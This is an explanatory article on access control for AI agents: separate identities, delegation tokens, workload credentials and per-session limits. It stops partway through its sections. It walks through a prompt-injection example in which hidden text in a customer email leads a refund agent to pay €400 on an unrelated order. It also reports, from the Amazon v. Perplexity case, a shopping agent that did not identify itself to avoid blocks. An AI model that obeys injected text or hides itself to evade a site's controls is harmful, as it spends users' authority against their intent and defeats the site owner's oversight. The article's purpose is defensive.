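# Access control for AI agents: separate identities, session credentials, action checks and logs

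## What an agent does with access, and why controls for people do not fit it

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, such as who may read a file, change a customer record or pay out money. Organisations have long applied it to people, who log in to accounts, and to programs, which run under accounts that administrators create for them. AI agents now use the same systems. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. A plain chatbot only writes text, whereas an agent can send an email, edit a database or issue a refund, using authority that somebody gave it.

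The range of things agents can do is growing quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools are in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, and a rising share of them take actions.

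Suppose Maria works in customer support for an online shop, and her employer allows her to refund up to €500 per order. A customer complains about an order, and Maria agrees that the shop owes €40. She asks an agent to refund €40 on order 1187 and email the customer. The customer's message also contains an instruction to refund €400 on order 2040, perhaps in white type or below a long signature. Maria doesn't notice the instruction, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the message.

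### One cycle of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a connection to a refund system. The harness does that: it is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the actions the model proposes. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the general pattern. The system takes in instructions, gathers more context on the strength of them, processes what it finds, may take an action and returns a response, often going back to the model several times on the way. For Maria's task the steps are these:

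1. Maria states the goal. The harness puts her request into the model's input, along with her employer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool: read a message, look up an order, issue a refund, send an email.
2. The model needs context and asks for the customer's message. The harness fetches it and adds its text to the model's input.
3. The model proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters: issue a refund, order 1187, €40. So far nothing has changed outside the model.
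4. The harness executes the call. It turns the proposal into a request to the shop's refund service and attaches a credential, which is data that proves to a service who is calling or what the caller may do. The refund service checks the request and either pays or refuses.
5. The harness adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. Here it would go on to the email and then stop.

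The harness holds the credential or can get it from a store, and the model does not need it. But a careless design can still put secrets in the model's input. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider a user who gives an agent credit card details in the prompt and tells it to stay within a budget. The safety of the card then depends on how reliably the model behaves.

The refund service is involved only at step 4. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that tools are often thin wrappers around interfaces that already existed. The service therefore receives much the same request that any other program would send it. That request contains a credential, an order number and an amount, but not Maria's goal or the customer's message. Surapani and colleagues trace much of the difficulty of agent security to this arrangement,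 in which the actor that chose the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

### The older vocabulary

Most of the terms for judging such a request are fifty years old. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access. A service that has authenticated Maria must still check whether she is authorized to refund this amount on this order. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, which also makes it the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, an organisation, a service or an agent, so long as others can name, limit and record its authority.

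"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" opens with the example of an airline. A booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the booking clerk so that the right level of management handles any police request for it. Nobody in the example is dishonest, and the limits exist because different jobs need different access.

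Three of their eight design principles matter most for agents. Least privilege gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", so any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check should be treated with suspicion. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such rules tends to block a legitimate request, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let a bad request through, possibly without anyone noticing.

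### What happens if the agent uses Maria's login

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it work inside the user's own account. According to South and colleagues, users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controlled a web browser, logged in themselves, and the browser kept the login as a cookie. They call this approach insecure because it limits the user's ability to revoke access, control permissions and audit what the agent did.

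Suppose Maria's employer takes this route. The agent reads the complaint, looks up order 1187 and refunds €40. It has also read the hidden line, which the model treats as part of the job, so the model next proposes refunding €400 on order 2040. The harness attaches Maria's credential and sends the request. The login is valid, the role includes refunds and the amount is below €500, so the refund service pays it.

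Nobody stole a password, and the refund service applied its rules correctly. The €500 limit did not help because the employer set it for someone who reads a complaint, notices when a demand makes no sense and expects to answer for the payment. Below €500, the effective control had always been Maria's judgement, which nobody exercised in this run. The shop's records list the €400 refund on order 2040 as Maria's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) states that no downstream log can distinguish an agent using a person's credential from the person.

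The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The attack is possible because Maria's request and the customer's message both reach the model as text through the same channel. An inbox is exposed to this attack because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, a much older problem.

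Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart or specify which to use for each file.

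Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not create one for a file he wasn't authorized to write to just by typing its name.

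Maria's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The customer has no authority over refunds, but the customer's text steers an agent that has some through Maria's login. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler in one respect. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in different parts of the code, so a programmer could mark which authority each part should use. A model's proposals have no such fixed places to mark. A request for €400 on order 2040 has the same form whether Maria's words or the customer's prompted it.

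Sharing a login is also bad practice for reasons unrelated to injection, which web developers faced long before agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arise when people give their passwords to outside applications. The application has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, for as long as the password lasts. The owner can cut off one application only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too, and a breach at any of them exposes everything the password protects. If an agent used Maria's login, it could access everything her account can, even if it needed only two tools for ten minutes, and stopping it would mean locking Maria out of her own work.

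OAuth, the standard Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with four separate roles. The resource owner is the user who can grant access, here Maria within the limits her employer sets. The client is the application that makes requests on her behalf, here the agent's harness. The authorization server authenticates Maria, obtains her approval and issues the client an access token, a credential with a limited lifetime and scope. The scope is the set of operations and resources the token permits. The resource server, here the refund service, accepts the token and carries out the request. The client never receives Maria's password. This removes most of the problems Hardt lists, but a token whose scope is only "refunds" would still allow the €400 refund.

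### What controls for people assume

Access controls for staff accounts rely on unstated assumptions about people. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock finds such assumptions even in BeyondCorp, Google's influential scheme for judging each request by the user's identity and the state of the device instead of by network location. BeyondCorp assumed a human at a device, acting at human speed. Such a person logs in each morning, carries one or two devices and generates few access decisions.

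*AI Identity* (2026) grounds human authentication in something the person is, has or knows, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. All of these attach to a single body that persists between sessions and resists copying. The paper holds that agents satisfy none of the three conditions, which is a little strong, since a harness can hold a secret key. But a second copy of the harness can hold the same key, and nothing comparable to a fingerprint ties either copy to one individual. A login screen also needs somebody to respond to it, while an agent may start work on a schedule at three in the morning. *AgentDID* (2026) adds that the usual identity systems rely on long sessions and central control of permissions. Maria keeps her account from the day she joins until the day she leaves, and the personnel department triggers most of the changes to it. The agent's session, which is one run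 on one task, may last a few minutes.

People work slowly, which limits the damage they can do even though nobody designed it as a control. Maria can misjudge only as many refunds as she can click through in a shift. According to Silverlock, an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it elsewhere before a control tuned to people has finished sampling the traffic, so an alarm may come too late. Agents also respond differently to refusal. A person who gets an error message usually reads it and stops, but Oswal and Cadeddu warn that an agent is the kind of caller that retries hardest when it cannot perform an action, and they designed their record of refused actions so that a looping agent could not fill it up.

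Agents also make it harder to tell who is answerable for an action. When Maria clicks a button marked "refund €400", the click records her decision. South contrasts clicks, form entries and menu choices, which are clear and auditable grants of intent, with the free text, documents, images or forwarded email threads from which an agent has to work out what the user authorised. Maria's instruction about order 1187 was free text, so the €400 entry under her name does not record a decision she made, though anyone who reads it in the ordinary way will conclude that it does.

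Silverlock argues that human controls applied to agents fail without producing an error message, by granting too much access for too long and recording too little of its use.

### Why a service account does not fit either

The usual alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program such as a payroll system or a nightly batch job. Silverlock notes that these accounts often have broad permissions and long-lived keys that are changed infrequently. An agent may finish its task in minutes while the key keeps working, and copies of the key may remain in memory or log files, where a thief can reuse them. Shorter-lived keys would address this, but deciding what the account should be able to do is harder.

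Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a reader can list every call a service makes by going through its code, but cannot learn what an agent will call this way, because a model selects the action at run time and composes its parameters. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, describe the difference in terms of control flow, the order in which a program's operations happen. In conventional distributed systems, the code fixes which component calls which and keeps that logic separate from untrusted data. An agent generates its control flow at run time from text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has observed.

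Permissions are easier to write for a fixed script than for the agent. Suppose Maria types an order number and an amount into a form, and a script calls the refund service once and sends a standard email. An administrator can read the script, find its two calls and write permissions to match. The wording of the complaint cannot affect either call, because no code connects them. The agent has much the same tools, but whether it uses them, how often, on which order and for what amount all depend on what it has read. If the employer wants one account that can handle any complaint, that account must be able to refund any order, including order 2040.

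A script is safer than an agent for any job that a form can capture. Companies turn to agents for the other jobs, where the necessary access is hardest to state in advance. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Meanwhile, many systems do not attempt fine-grained limits on access. *AC4A* (2026), which proposes a permission framework for agents, criticises the all-or-nothing choice that forces users to trust an agent with more capability than the task needs.

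Service accounts also depend on an administrator to create them. But anyone who can call a model's API can build an agent, so Oswal and Cadeddu expect a company to discover its agents after the fact, much as it discovers unapproved software. If agents share a service account, its log entries would show that the refund agent paid €400, but not that it acted on Maria's request.

| | Human user | Service account | Agent |
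|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lifetime | Years | Months or years | Often a single task |
| Who chooses each action | The person | The programmer, in advance | The model, at run time |
| What an administrator can know beforehand | The duties of the job | The calls in the code | The available tools, but not how the agent will use them |
| Pace | Human | Machine speed, in a fixed pattern | Machine speed, in a pattern that varies |
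| How hostile text can redirect it | By deceiving the person | Through a flaw in the code | Through prompt injection, even when the code works as written |

### Fast users or ordinary programs

This argument may overstate how different agents are. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and a clerk in a hurry might also have paid the €400. An agent is also software that sends requests to services, and engineers have decades of practice in securing that. South's white paper emphasises what is new about agents, but it treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, to which the established principles of authentication and authorization apply in full. It also describes existing OAuth frameworks as working well under two conditions, both of which Maria's task meets: the agent stays within one organisation's systems, and the user is present while it runs.

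OAuth can establish which client is calling and that Maria approved it, but it can't by itself establish that a refund on order 2040 belongs to the task she described. An agent also differs from a gullible clerk. An employer can train a clerk, question her afterwards and hold her responsible, and a trick that works on her may fail on her colleague. If many sessions run on the same model, wording that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest.

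The size of the practical difference is uncertain. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds controls for agents and report no measured outcomes, and Silverlock's paper is also a supplier's proposal. Both arguments rest on how agents work, which the refund example illustrates, and neither includes a comparison of losses under old and new controls.

The principles of access control do not need replacing for agents. Surapani and colleagues write that no individual principle in their review is new, and Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, "every program and every user", already covers agents. Least privilege still applies, but privileges have to be set for each task. Privileges broad enough for everything an agent might do are too broad for refunding €40 on order 1187. Even for one task, the least privilege needed can be unclear because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may choose between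 plans that need different access. Their example is an assistant that can process records locally or send them to an outside service. Silverlock adds that a company might review its employees' privileges every quarter, whereas large numbers of short-lived agents need continuous review.

Fail-safe defaults, which refuse any action that no rule permits, become more useful with agents. If nobody can list in advance what an agent will attempt, a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, so refusing by default is the sounder starting point. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose model reliably pursues what its users intend, needs limits on its authority, because that authority comes from the deployment and not from the model. Access control will not fix every weakness in agents. *AC4A* notes that access control alone has never prevented buffer overflows or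 phishing either, yet nobody would call a system secure without it.

Complete mediation, the principle of checking every access, also applies to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. An agent that uses Maria's login fails this condition at the first tool call, because the refund service checks the request against Maria's authority even though the caller is an agent acting for her on one order.

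## Giving the agent an identity separate from the user's

When Maria's agent uses her login, the refund service can't tell from a request whether she or the agent wrote it. Her employer could instead run the agent under a service account, or give it its own identity and let it act on her behalf. All three arrangements can produce the €40 refund she asked for, but they differ in how well they help someone find out who issued the €400 refund on order 2040 and prevent another.

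### Three arrangements for the same refund

Security engineers call the agent's use of Maria's login impersonation, because the service identifies the agent only as Maria. The term doesn't imply dishonesty, since Maria may have set this up herself. An auditor can later prove only that someone or something used her login to pay €400. Showing whether it was Maria requires other evidence, such as files the harness happened to keep. An administrator also can't stop the agent without cutting off Maria's access.

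Suppose instead that all the support agents in the company share one service account. The refund service receives only the account's key, so an auditor cannot trace the €400 to any employee's task, and the service cannot apply different limits to different employees. If a trainee may refund only €50 and the shared account may refund €500, the trainee can get a €500 refund by asking the agent for it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, but without a hidden instruction. Disabling the account doesn't affect Maria's login, but it stops her colleagues' agents as well as hers.

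Under delegation, Maria passes part of her authority to the agent, and the credential identifies them both. The refund service can then apply two limits, Maria's €500 and a lower one for the agent, say €100. The lower limit blocks the €400 refund. If the employer gives the agent the same limit as Maria, the refund goes through, so a separate identity stops the attack only if the agent also has a tighter rule. An auditor can prove that the authorization server allowed the refund agent to act for Maria and that the agent's token accompanied the request, but not that she wanted the refund. An administrator can disable the agent, or withdraw only Maria's delegation to it, while she carries on working.

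Some agents run without a user's request, such as one that starts every night to look for duplicate charges. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, allows such an agent to obtain a token on its own behalf. This is simpler to build than delegation, so a team in a hurry may use it even when a person did request the task. The agent then has its own identity but also the weaknesses of a service account, because its requests no longer show whose authority it is using.

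### A token that identifies both Maria and the agent

When a user delegates authority directly, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorization code grant, one of OAuth's two main ways to obtain a token for delegation. Maria's browser opens a page on the authorization server, where she logs in, preferably with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, and approves the access. The server then gives the harness a short-lived code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. To make the exchange, the harness must prove the agent's identity with the agent's own credential, so the server authenticates Maria and the agent separately.

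The harness may already hold a token for Maria, perhaps from the support application in which she works. It can then use *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard that the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The harness sends the authorization server two tokens, a subject token that represents Maria and an actor token that represents the agent. The server checks them both, decides whether this agent may act for this user, and returns a new token for the refund service. Leaving out the technical fields, the new token might contain:

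```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "scope": "refunds"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement by the authorization server about the token. The subject claim, `sub`, identifies the person whose authority is in use, and the actor claim, `act`, identifies the party using it. The audience claim, `aud`, restricts the token to the refund service. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the harness cannot replace Maria's name with a manager's without invalidating the signature. Maria's original token can list who is allowed to act for her in a `may_act` claim, which RFC 8693 also defines.

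The same standard lets the server issue a token with Maria as the subject and no actor. This counts as impersonation under the standard, even though nobody has shared a password. A company can therefore adopt OAuth and stop its staff giving passwords to agents, yet still have records that show only Maria.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues instead puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, the claim that identifies the application that obtained the token. For Maria's refund, both methods give the same information. The information can differ when one agent passes work to another, because the application that obtained the latest token may not be the one Maria approved.

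Either way, the service has to read both the user's and the agent's identifiers. A refund service built before agents existed may look up only the subject, Maria, and apply her full permissions. The draft therefore requires services to use both identifiers when deciding whether to allow access. This could be the slow part of the work for many companies, because they have to change every service an agent can reach, while they can start issuing the tokens after one change to the authorization server.

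### How the agent proves which agent it is

A common shortcut for giving an agent its own credential is to use a static API key, a fixed string that the harness sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an antipattern for agent identity. A static key has the weaknesses of a service account's long-lived key, and it does not identify its holder.

The draft proposes treating an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running piece of software. Large companies already run many workloads that have to recognise one another without a person present to type a password. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is one widely used solution. A SPIFFE identifier, such as `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent`, consists of a trust domain, which one organisation administers, and a path within it. An IETF working group called WIMSE, for Workload Identity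 in Multi-System Environments, is generalising the format. The draft requires every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier.

An identifier alone doesn't prove which program sent it, because any program can send the same text. When the refund agent starts, a provisioning component gathers evidence about it, such as the platform it runs on, measurements of its software and the records of the system that launched it. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent can then authenticate by proving that it holds the key. This partly answers the complaint that agents have nothing like a fingerprint. Nobody has to give the agent a secret in advance, because the platform can check what the program is and where it started.

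The evidence covers the software and the environment it runs in, but not the model's reasoning. A refund agent that has just read the hidden line about order 2040 is still running the same approved code on the same approved machine, so it would pass every check. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal one.

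The agent can present its credential when it opens an encrypted connection using mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. But companies often place a proxy or gateway in front of their services. The proxy ends the agent's connection and opens another to the refund service, so the service authenticates the proxy and can't verify the agent's identity from the connection. In such systems, the agent can sign each request instead, and the signature still reaches the service through the proxy.

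### Model, product, deployment or single run

The draft's rule of one identifier per agent doesn't specify what counts as one agent. The refund agent's identifier could refer to its language model, the commercial product, the employer's installation of that product or the single run that handles order 1187.

The model is a poor basis for an agent's identity because the same model may run inside thousands of unrelated agents, and one harness may switch between models in the middle of a task. The model also holds no key and opens no connection, so it has nothing to authenticate with. Its version still matters, because changing the model can change the agent's behavior while the identifier stays the same. The draft lets a credential carry extra attributes about the agent, which could include the model version.

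An outside service can use a product identifier to determine which company made the agent. But if every customer's installation shares that identifier, Maria's employer cannot permit its own refund agent while refusing another customer's, and a service that blocks one misbehaving installation blocks them all. Giving the employer's installation its own identifier avoids both problems, and that identifier lasts long enough for an administrator to write permissions for it.

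An identifier for each run would let the employer stop the run handling order 1187 without stopping the others. But administrators can't write rules for identifiers that last only minutes, so the rules need a more stable one. The most workable design seems to be an identifier for the installation, or for each long-lived agent within it, plus a separate session identifier for each run. Kasselman and colleagues require the agent's identifier to stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, because permissions, delegations and audit records all depend on it.

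*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an author at the AI company Anthropic, considers platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent an opaque identifier, meaning one that carries no readable information, and never assigns it to another agent. If identifiers were reused, a new agent could inherit permissions meant for a deleted one, and an investigator could attribute the deleted agent's actions to its successor. The platform runs a separate issuer for each customer, which signs the statement an agent presents to request an access token. A service has to establish trust in the issuer only once, using the keys the issuer publishes, so nobody has to register each new agent by hand, which would be impractical on a platform that creates agents all day.

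In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks whether information about an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only as long as a task. The paper is a consultation on a possible project and sets no requirements.

### Workloads, authenticated delegation and decentralised identifiers

Treating agents as workloads is the approach that has advanced furthest in the standards bodies. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues defines no new protocol. They argue that many teams are reinventing existing mechanisms and that the results may not work together. By September 2026 the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, named after the Agent Identity Management System it describes. Adoption means that the group has accepted the text as a basis for its work, but can still change any part of it. Kasselman and colleagues work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity,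 OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell identity products, so reusing existing standards suits them commercially, though it also suits any customer that has already deployed those standards.

The workload approach fits Maria's task well because her employer controls the agent, the authorization server and the refund service. It fits less well if the agent has to ask an outside courier where the parcel is. The courier is not in the employer's trust domain, and it may care less about which software is calling than about whether a real customer or company is accountable for the request.

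South and colleagues designed authenticated delegation for cases like this. It extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, in which an identity provider issues a signed ID token that identifies the user to a website. The scheme adds an agent ID token that describes the agent, and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent to act within stated limits. The courier could verify all three tokens with methods that websites already use for human logins. But the courier has to trust the identity provider that Maria's employer uses, and if that provider takes part in each login, it can learn which outside services the agents visit.

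Decentralised identifiers, which the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised, are meant to reduce dependence on central identity providers, because no central provider has to issue them. The holder of a cryptographic key controls an identifier and publishes a document listing the identifier's public keys. Other parties can then sign credentials about the holder. For instance, a shop could sign a statement that an agent works for its support department. *AgentDID* proposes this approach for agents.

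Decentralised identifiers are most attractive when agents from many organisations meet and no single authority covers them all. But anyone can quickly create a thousand of them, and control of a key does not show who will pay for a mistaken refund. The courier would still need a credential from somebody it trusts, which brings back much of the dependence the scheme was meant to remove. Inside Maria's company, the employer both issues and checks the identity, so decentralisation adds work without solving any problem the employer has. An employer could also combine the designs, using workload identifiers internally and attaching a delegation token when an agent calls an outside service.

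### Coding agents and code commits

All of these designs assume that the agent can have its own credential, but many agents run under a person's existing account. A coding agent on a developer's laptop, for example, usually runs as the developer. The operating system grants permissions to the logged-in user, so any command the agent runs can read the files she can read. These may include the keys she uses to log in to servers and the cloud service tokens her command-line tools have saved. Giving the agent a separate identifier in one OAuth token makes little difference if it can also read her unrestricted credentials.

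A company can separate the agent's identity from the user's by running the agent in a container or virtual machine, or under a different operating-system user, and giving it only the files and credentials for the project. This is somewhat less convenient. The agent is useful partly because it works with the tools the developer has already set up, and each tool now has to be configured a second time.

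It is also hard to prove whether a developer or her agent made a commit, which is a saved change to a software project. Git, the most common program for managing commits, has separate fields for the author of a change and the committer who recorded it. These fields could name the developer and her agent separately, but both contain plain text that anyone can set, so neither proves who made the change. Some coding agents add a line that credits them as co-author, but anyone can write that line too, and the developer can delete it.

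A cryptographic signature on the commit is stronger evidence. But if the agent signs with the developer's key, the signature proves only that somebody with access to her key made the commit, and a reader will naturally take it as her approval. It would be better for the agent to sign with its own key and push its changes under its own account on the code-hosting service. The developer can then review the changes and approve the merge under her name, and the project's history shows which of them did what. When a developer and an agent edit the same file line by line, as is now common, it's hard to see what record of authorship would be accurate.

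### Browser agents and signed requests

Browser agents raise the problem on other people's systems. An agent in a customer's browser sends her login cookie, so a shop can't tell from the cookie whether she or the agent clicked.

Browsers and crawlers have traditionally identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that describes the software making the request. An agent can use it to announce itself, but a dishonest agent can copy the string of an ordinary browser, and a malicious crawler can copy that of a respected search engine. Websites have tried to compensate by checking network addresses, but addresses change and many programs may share one.

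Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers at Cloudflare and Google brought to the IETF in 2025, replaces the announcement with a signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the address of the site it is calling and has an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere or much later.
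3. The request includes a pointer to the operator's directory.
4. The receiving website fetches the public key, checks the signature and applies whatever rule it has for that operator.

The method uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard that Kasselman and colleagues also suggest for workloads behind a proxy. It establishes which operator's key signed the request, but not which customer the agent is working for or whether she approved the purchase, so a shop would still need her login or a delegation token. Above all, the method works only if operators want their agents to be recognisable, and they may have good reason not to.

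### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute over this question began with Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released to the public in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on websites at the user's direction. On Amazon's store, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. This description comes from Smith (2026), who wrote for three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

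Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit this. According to the law firm Cooley's account of the case, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay within the public parts of its website. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a person's. Smith considered the user-agent string central to the dispute. Perplexity had chosen not to send a string disclosing that the agent was active, and such a string would have let Amazon block it. The parties disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant.

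Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under direction from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity should be responsible for what it does. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in the user's address at the checkout. Smith relied on a technical description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), filed in support of Perplexity for that digital-rights group, Mozilla and others. According to that description, only the user's browser, not Perplexity's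 servers, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because the law refers to access by a person and the Assistant is a tool. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for assisting unauthorised access.

The opinion is narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so it assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the facts then on record. Smith left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity might be liable under other kinds of law. The opinion also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and it does not establish that agents may conceal what they are.

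*Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reported in August that Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December. A federal judge in California trimmed the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them.

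Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that a user's details go into secure storage. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta could store a password where the model can't read it while the software around the model uses it to log in. This would protect the password from prompt injection, but Amazon would still receive a login that looks like the customer's own.

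These disputes show a weakness in any voluntary scheme for identifying agents. Amazon's terms bar an agent that identifies itself from customers' accounts, so developers have an incentive to leave their agents unidentified, since those may get in until Amazon detects them. A better signature does not remove that incentive. Amazon has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out because it sells its own, but it also has legitimate reasons to want to know what is operating inside its customers' accounts.

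### Whether identifying the agent exposes its user

Another objection to agent identity is that a stable identifier attached to every request could let websites link a person's activities across the web. If only one person uses an agent, identifying the agent in effect identifies that person. Websites could also treat people worse for using an agent, or for using the wrong company's agent, including people who rely on one because a disability makes ordinary web pages hard to use. Browsers do not ordinarily have to prove which company made them to load a page, and an open web arguably depends on that.

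The usual reply is that a service can hold someone accountable without learning everything about them. With Web Bot Auth, an operator can use the same key for all its customers, so a signature identifies the operator but not the customer. In delegation, the authorization server can give Maria a different identifier at each service, so the services can't match their records. Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that work at only one service and expire quickly. Where a token would reveal too much, they prefer an opaque one, which the service must ask the authorization server to interpret. They also require that a user's identity not reach unrelated services.

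Some of these protections conflict with the controls they accompany. If all of an operator's customers share one key, a website cannot block a single misbehaving agent without blocking the rest, and it has to ask the operator to identify that agent. An opaque token reveals less to the service, but every check the service makes on the token is visible to the authorization server.

The reply is strongest where the user has already logged in. Maria's employer knows that she works there, and Amazon knows which customer's account is open, so disclosing that an agent is acting reveals little more about either person and helps explain what happened in the account. The case for identification is much weaker when an agent reads public pages, because the user would otherwise be nearly anonymous and no account or payment is at stake. A sensible rule would require more identification for acting than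 for reading, though a website could still use whatever agents disclose to block them.

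## Credentials issued for one session

The refund agent keeps its own identity for as long as the employer runs it, and that identity's permissions have to be broad enough to handle any complaint. For Maria's task, the agent needs a second, narrower credential that covers a €40 refund on order 1187 and expires within minutes.

### From dispatch to expiry

Silverlock gives the job of issuing this credential to a component he calls an identity broker. The broker acts at dispatch, the moment when a person or a scheduler starts the agent. The credential identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and it expires no later than the task ends. For Maria's refund, its life might run as follows:

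1. Maria starts the task in the support application, which creates a session identifier and works out the most the agent may do. In Silverlock's design, it starts from a template that somebody approved for this kind of task, and keeps only what Maria's authority, the agent's authority and the rules of each service all permit.
2. The harness asks the authorization server for a token exchange. Along with the tokens for Maria and the agent, it sends the address of the refund service and the limits for the task.
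3. The server issues a new token for the refund service alone. Maria's original token may also have covered customer records and refunds of up to €500.
4. The harness attaches the new token to the refund request. The refund service checks the token and pays.
5. If the task takes longer than the token lasts, the harness asks for another. Under Silverlock's rules a renewal cannot widen the original limits or extend the session past its maximum length.
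6. The token expires, and the refund service refuses it from then on. Nobody has to remember to cancel it, though expiry doesn't reverse a refund that the service has already paid.

Leaving out some technical fields, the harness's request in step 2 contains:

```
grant_type:            urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token:         (Maria's token)
actor_token:           (the refund agent's credential)
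resource:              https://refunds.shop.example
authorization_details: (refund, order 1187, at most €40)
```

The standard allows the server performing the exchange to return a token with a narrower audience or scope than the one it received, but as Silverlock notes, the server's own policy determines what it issues. A carelessly configured server could accept this request and return a token with all of Maria's permissions.

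A second exchange may take place inside the refund service, which could consist of several programs, such as one that looks up the order and another that sends the money. Kasselman and colleagues advise against passing the access token from one program to the next. An attacker who found it in a log file or crash report could use it to start a new refund for a larger amount. The service can instead exchange it for a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with its original details and so can't be used to refund a different amount.

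### The token for Maria's refund

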